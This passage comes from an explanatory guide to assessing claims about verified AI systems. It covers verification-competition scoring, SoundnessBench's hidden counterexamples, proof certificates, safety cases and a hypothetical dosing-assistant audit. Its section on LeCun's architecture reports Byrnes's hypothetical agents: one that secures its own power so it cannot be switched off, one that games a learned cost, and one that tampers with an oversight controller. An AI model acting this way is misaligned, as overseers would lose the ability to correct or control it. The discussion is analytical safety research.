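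Looking for a counterexample often takes the least effort of any step and can be the most decisive, because one counterexample refutes a claim about all inputs, however long the proof of that claim is. Murray, for instance, refuted certificates from a program that he had helped to verify. Outsiders should search even if the designers already have. In 2020, Tramèr and three colleagues defeated all 13 of the published robustness defences they re-evaluated, although the designers had tested those defences against attacks. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, so researchers should report which methods they used and how long they searched.

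When comparing the model with the code, the researcher should first look for steps in the code that the model omits, then compare number formats and version numbers. The final report should give a reason for each unchecked item, because "the designers did not release the weights" and "no existing tool can do this" call for different responses from the reader.

### What each level of access allows

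| Access to | What it allows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The paper | Steps 1 to 3, checking proofs written out by hand, and looking for cases the definitions miss | Whether the machine-checked proofs and the program exist as described |
| Proofs and code | Rerunning the proofs, inspecting axioms, and comparing the model with the code | How the trained components behave |
| Weights | Running verifiers and attacks on the networks, and measuring rounding errors | How a particular hospital has installed the system |
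| The running system | Testing all the components together, with real data entry and updates | Whether untested inputs cause failures |

These levels don't always come in this order. Someone who can only send requests to a running system may find a counterexample within minutes, but can't prove that none exist.

In 2026, outsiders' access depends heavily on what they are assessing. Verification tools are among the most open. Beyer and Strejček report in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* that every tool in the software verification competition SV-COMP must be downloadable under a licence that lets anyone evaluate it and publish the results. The neural network verification competition VNN-COMP is less strict. PyRAT, which came third, has a closed-source licence, so outsiders can't check its code for errors.

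Access to AI models themselves is more uneven. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run a verifier on it, if the model is small enough. Developers of most leading commercial models let outsiders send requests and read replies but keep the weights private. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models before release, but under voluntary agreements, so the developers strongly influence what the institutes can examine.

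### Counterexamples that anyone can rerun

A good counterexample can be checked without trusting whoever found it. If a verifier reports that a label reader fails on a particular photograph, anyone with the weights can run the reader on that photograph to check.

When two tools disagree in the verification competition VNN-COMP, the tool that claims a violation wins only if it supplies a valid counterexample. A wrong answer loses 15 times as many points as a right one gains, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess has more than a 15 in 16 chance of being right.

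Ladner and colleagues describe stricter checks for the 2026 competition. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, which could make two contradictory answers both count as correct. For example, if the permitted range for a pixel is 0.4 to 0.6, and the network fails at 0.600001 but nowhere inside the range, one tool could prove the property for the stated range while another reported a counterexample just outside it. The input must now lie exactly within the range, and the organisers run the network on it themselves, with fixed software versions. If the output violates the property only when they allow a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the input still gets its points, but the result can't count against a tool that reported a proof.

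Under the rules, a tool can be penalised for correctly reporting a violation if it doesn't supply a counterexample that the organisers accept. Agate, an early version of a new tool, never supplied one and received 955 penalties in the main track, though most of its answers were probably right. For example, it received 661 penalties on the sentence classifiers of the safeNLP benchmark, where the best tools found 662 genuine violations. NeuralSAT received 86 penalties on the same benchmark, and without them it would have finished third overall instead of fourth.

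Benchmarks are a weaker test of claimed proofs, because a program that always answered "proved" would get full marks on a benchmark where no tool can find a counterexample. In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of the vision transformer benchmark, but its results later turned out to be unsound. ACT also reported proofs for every instance in 2026.

### Testing verifiers with hidden counterexamples

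Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test claimed proofs that no other tool can refute. They trained 26 small networks to give the wrong answer at points chosen in advance and the right answer everywhere else an attack might search. They then ran strong attacks, including one with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps per start, and kept only the 206 planted counterexamples that no attack found. Any verifier that reports a proof for one of these instances is wrong, because each has a known counterexample.

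Three well-known verifiers did so:

| Verifier | Kind of network | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT | Average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| Marabou (2023 version) | Tanh units | 10 of 18 |
| Marabou (2023 version) | Vision transformer | 19 of 20 |

The figures for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT come from runs that split on the network's units. Both tools had the same bug because they share a software library, auto_LiRPA. An average pooling layer slides a window across the image and replaces the values inside it with their average. The library always treated the window as moving by its own width. In these networks it didn't, so the library computed bounds for a different network without warning. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in how their tool worked with an outside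 solver, but didn't find the exact cause.

A researcher who reruns a proof with a second verifier should check that the two tools don't share the code the proof depends on. Agreement between α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which share such code, would have added very little confidence in the average pooling results.

SoundnessBench also includes ordinary instances without planted counterexamples, so that developers can't do well with a tool that never verifies anything. Kaulen and colleagues report that every SoundnessBench instance in the 2025 competition had a counterexample, which made errors easy to identify but removed this protection. In 2026, five tools each proved 14 of the 60 instances, and the organisers accepted these proofs. NeuralSAT received eight penalties, and α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, received one. The published counts don't separate false proofs from missing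 or invalid counterexamples, so these nine penalties may not all be for soundness errors.

A clean result on this benchmark is only limited evidence that a verifier is sound. Its networks have at most 75 inputs, and a bug in how the verifier handles a type of layer they don't contain would go unnoticed.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

Ideally, a verifier would supply evidence for each proof, as it already does for each violation. SV-COMP has gone furthest toward requiring this. When a tool reports that a program violates a property, it must usually supply a violation witness, which describes a run that leads to the failure. For many kinds of program, it must also supply a correctness witness when it reports that the property holds. Separate programs called validators, mostly written by other teams, then check the witnesses.

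Suppose a program keeps a running total of a patient's doses, starting at zero, and releases an order for d mg only if total + d ≤ 5. The property to verify is that the total never exceeds 5 mg. A correctness witness might be the invariant 0 ≤ total ≤ 5. The validator checks the invariant by induction and confirms that it implies the property. Neither check depends on how the verifier found the invariant. If a faulty version of the program checked only that d ≤ 5, a violation witness could consist of two orders of 3 mg.

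Checking should be much easier than finding a proof, so the organisers give validators less time. A verifier has 15 minutes of processor time, while a validator has five minutes for a correctness witness and 90 seconds for a violation witness. In 2026, validators for C programs analysed 229,118 witnesses from the competition's verifiers. Where the competition requires a witness, a right answer scores points only if at least one validator confirms it. A right proof scores two points and a wrong one loses 32, while a correctly reported violation scores one point and a false alarm loses 16. A guess therefore raises the expected score only if it has more than about a 94% chance of being right, almost the same threshold as in VNN-COMP.

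Beyer and Strejček also note that the competition doesn't support correctness witnesses for memory safety or for its categories of programs with arrays or floating-point numbers. A neural network written in C consists largely of arrays of floating-point numbers, so a proof about its code would probably have no witness to check. Validators can also be wrong. When the organisers don't know whether a witness is correct, they go by the validators' votes if at least two validators reach a verdict and at least 75% of those agree.

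Some network verifiers can now output a proof certificate, which is a list of cases and a short calculation for each. The two-pixel label reader, whose pixels lie between 0.4 and 0.6, shows how this works. A counterexample would need a margin of zero or less, which leads to a contradiction in each case:

| Case | Inequalities to add | Result |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ inactive | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, −x₁ ≤ −0.4, −x₂ ≤ −0.4 | 0 ≤ −0.8 |
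| h₁ active, h₂ inactive | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5, −x₁ ≤ −0.4, −x₂ ≤ −0.4 | 0 ≤ −0.3 |
| Both active | −x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 0.5, x₁ ≤ 0.6, −3x₂ ≤ −1.2 | 0 ≤ −0.1 |

The first inequality in each row comes from the case and the supposed counterexample, and the others come from the pixels' limits. A checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility, that the inequalities are the right ones, and that they add up to a false statement. It can do this with exact fractions in a few hundred lines of code. The verifier may have used a graphics processor and a lot of clever search to find the cases, but a bug in that search can't make the checker accept a false certificate.

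Certificates can be very large, because a hard instance may need millions of cases. Zhou and colleagues point out that the proof-producing tools they knew of each worked with only one verifier, so these tools couldn't check results from most other verifiers. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring certificates in the competition as a longer-term goal. Even a correct certificate usually applies to the network in exact arithmetic, so rounding remains a separate problem.

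Lean was designed to allow independent checking of proofs. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks every step of a finished proof. Anyone can also export the proof and check it with a program that doesn't share the kernel's code, such as nanoda, written in Rust, or Lean4Lean, written in Lean itself. For a false theorem to pass every check, a bug would have to affect the kernel and the other checkers in the same way. The researcher still has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses.

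### LeCun's architecture, assessed from its paper

Some architectures are published without proofs or code to rerun. Yann LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, for example, describes a design for an AI agent made of several modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts what different actions would lead to, and the agent chooses the actions with the lowest predicted cost. The intrinsic cost module determines what counts as costly by outputting a single number for the agent's current "discomfort". A separate module, the critic, learns to predict this number for future situations.

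*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Steven Byrnes, 2023) examines the claim that such an agent would be "controllable and steerable". Under the procedure, this claim counts as asserted. It has the form "an agent that chooses the plan with the lowest predicted cost C has the property P", but LeCun's paper gives no formula or program for C, only examples such as a high cost for pain or low battery charge, and a low cost for new experiences or for seeing people happy.

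Byrnes therefore had to reconstruct the missing definition before he could look for counterexamples. He first considered pain, hunger and curiosity. An agent that minimises the risk of an empty battery has a reason to secure its own power supply, in case people decide not to recharge it. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, because an agent that has been switched off can rarely achieve its goal.

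Byrnes then considered how an engineer might build the social part of the cost. People could watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as "Are nearby humans experiencing joy?" and "Is a human in pain right now?" Engineers could train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it and install it in the cost module. His counterexample is an agent that straps people into beds and gives them heroin, since the people might appear joyful, free of pain and full of praise.

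He also objects more generally that the agent searches for plans on which the learned scores are wrong. Suppose the predicted cost is accurate for almost every plan, but far too low for one plan in a million. A random plan would almost certainly be scored correctly, so ordinary tests would show excellent results. But an agent that compares ten million plans will encounter about ten exceptions and may well choose one, because their predicted costs are the lowest. Byrnes argues that this can happen both in the network that scores situations and in the critic that predicts future scores.

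A commenter on the post objected that the cost module receives the world model's internal representation, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might make the first error less serious but wouldn't remove either one. He also noticed a possible conflict between the cost module, which must never change, and the world model, which continues to learn. As the world model learns, the cost module could end up reading internal variables that no longer mean what they did when engineers built it. Researchers can examine this question of coherence between interfaces without taking a view on how dangerous AI is. Another commenter suggested making the world model learn very slowly, which would reduce the mismatch but also the agent's ability to learn.

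*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), a reply on the same forum, proposes adding an "Altruism Controller" that tracks how much of each plan's appeal comes from social goals and how much from goals like acquiring power. If the balance looks unusual, the agent plans again. The reply concedes that the controller could fail or the agent could tamper with it. A commenter answered that it was unclear what source code would match the description, so the modified design has the same gap as the original.

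Byrnes's critique shows that the paper doesn't support its claim of controllability. The critique doesn't show that every version of the architecture would be uncontrollable, because the counterexamples concern his own reconstruction, and he acknowledges that LeCun may have meant something else. He also thinks a suitable cost function probably exists, since people have comparable drives and are sometimes kind.

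LeCun (2023) presented the same modular design under the name "Objective-Driven AI" in slides from July of that year. In talks since then, he has proposed fixed "guardrail" objectives that the agent must always satisfy. These objectives would need the same kind of definition as the intrinsic cost.

Researchers at Meta have since built parts of the design. V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, learned from over a million hours of footage to predict video. After training on about 62 hours of robot video, a version of it could plan how a robot arm should move an object. The cost was the difference between the predicted result and a picture of the goal. These experiments are good evidence that the world model can support planning, but they don't test the intrinsic cost module, which Byrnes questioned.

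### Safety cases

A hospital deciding whether to use a system needs more than a list of separate verdicts. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other industries combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. They divide a main claim into smaller ones and give evidence for each, and they must also explain why the smaller claims are enough to establish the main one.

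Suppose the main claim is that at most one order in 500 exceeds the patient's true limit. A proof about the checker and release step shows that this can happen only if the label reader outputs too low a concentration or the limit in the record is too high. The designers then need evidence for two rates:

| Possible cause | Evidence | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's concentration is too low | 30,000 test readings with none too low | 0.01% |
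| The recorded limit is too high | 3,000 audited records with none too high | 0.1% |
| Either | Sum of the two | 0.11% |

The total is below 0.2%, so the claim holds if the test readings and audited records resemble those behind future orders. Each bound has 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. The proof makes the argument much simpler because the designers don't have to estimate how often the planner requests too much. Almost all of the remaining uncertainty in the table concerns the record, so another 3,000 audited records would lower the total more than another 30,000 photographs.

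An assessor can also apply the seven steps to a safety case, paying special attention to the links between claims. Here, the proof has to cover the program the hospital runs. If the release step can use an outdated limit, the table is missing a third possible cause.

People can also write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006, a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan and killed 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that many of those responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork. An outside assessor can reduce this risk by asking what evidence would have made the designers reject the main claim.

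### An assessment of the dosing assistant

In a hypothetical example, the designers publish *A Formally Verified Dosing Assistant* with a Lean proof, a TLA+ model of how the components communicate, the program code, the label reader's weights and 1,000 test photographs. Outsiders can query the planner, a commercial language model, but can't download it, and they have no access to the hospital's installation.

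An outside researcher finds five claims in the abstract:

1. "No order ever exceeds the patient's limit."
2. "The label reader is robust to poor label images."
3. "The components never contradict one another."
4. "The planner recommends suitable doses."
5. "The assistant is safe for use on any ward."

The designers have a Lean proof for the first claim. For the second, they ran α,β-CROWN with a radius of 2/255 and certified 910 of the 1,000 photographs. For the third, the model checker TLC found no state in which a released order exceeds the limit on record. They tested the fourth on 500 requests, and 485 of the planner's doses fell within ranges set by a pharmacist. They assert the fifth without a proof or test.

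The Lean proof passes both the kernel and an independent checker. It depends on the three standard axioms and a fourth, `reader_not_low`, which states that the reader's output is never lower than the true concentration. The paper mentions this fourth axiom once, in an appendix, as "a standard perception assumption".

The researcher tries to violate the assumption by photographing a vial of 10 mg/ml under a bright lamp. In the seventh photograph, glare hides the zero and the reader outputs 1 mg/ml, so the checker can pass ten times the permitted dose. The researcher publishes this photograph so that anyone with the weights and code can repeat the test. The photograph doesn't contradict any of the reader's certificates, because it is far from the certified photographs.

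Next, the researcher compares the TLA+ model with the code. The model reads the limit and releases the order in a single step, but the code does this in two database operations. When the researcher splits the model's step in two, TLC finds a run in which a doctor lowers the limit between the two operations and the order still goes out. A test with a one-second delay between the operations produces the same failure in the real program.

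When the researcher reruns α,β-CROWN on a slower graphics processor, it certifies 905 photographs and times out on the other five. The researcher also repeats the 500 planner requests. The company has replaced the language model since the designers tested it, and now only 470 doses fall within the pharmacist's ranges.

| Claim | Evidence offered | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Orders never exceed the limit | Proved, with an added axiom | False as worded. The theorem is correct, but the glare photograph violates its assumption about the reader. |
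| 2. Robust to poor images | Proved for small changes to 910 photographs | Confirmed for 905 of them at a radius of 2/255. False for glare. |
| 3. No contradictions | Proved for the TLA+ model | True of the model but false of the code, which can release an order that the record no longer permits. |
| 4. Suitable doses | Tested, 97% | Not reproduced. The current planner scores 94%, and the version that the designers tested is no longer available. |
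| 5. Safe on any ward | Asserted | Unsupported, and the failures under claims 1 and 3 count against it. |

The designers can repair the third claim by locking the record during a release and running TLC again on a model that matches the code. The first claim needs different wording: "No order exceeds the limit on record when the order is released, provided that the label reader does not report too low a concentration." Even the reworded claim will be true of the program only after they add the lock.

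The researcher lists three things that were not checked. The installation is closed, so nobody outside the hospital could confirm that it runs the published weights. The researcher had no photographs from the ward, so the rate at which glare causes misreadings there is unknown. No available tool can prove anything useful about the planner's choice of dose, so further access would allow more tests of that claim but not a proof.
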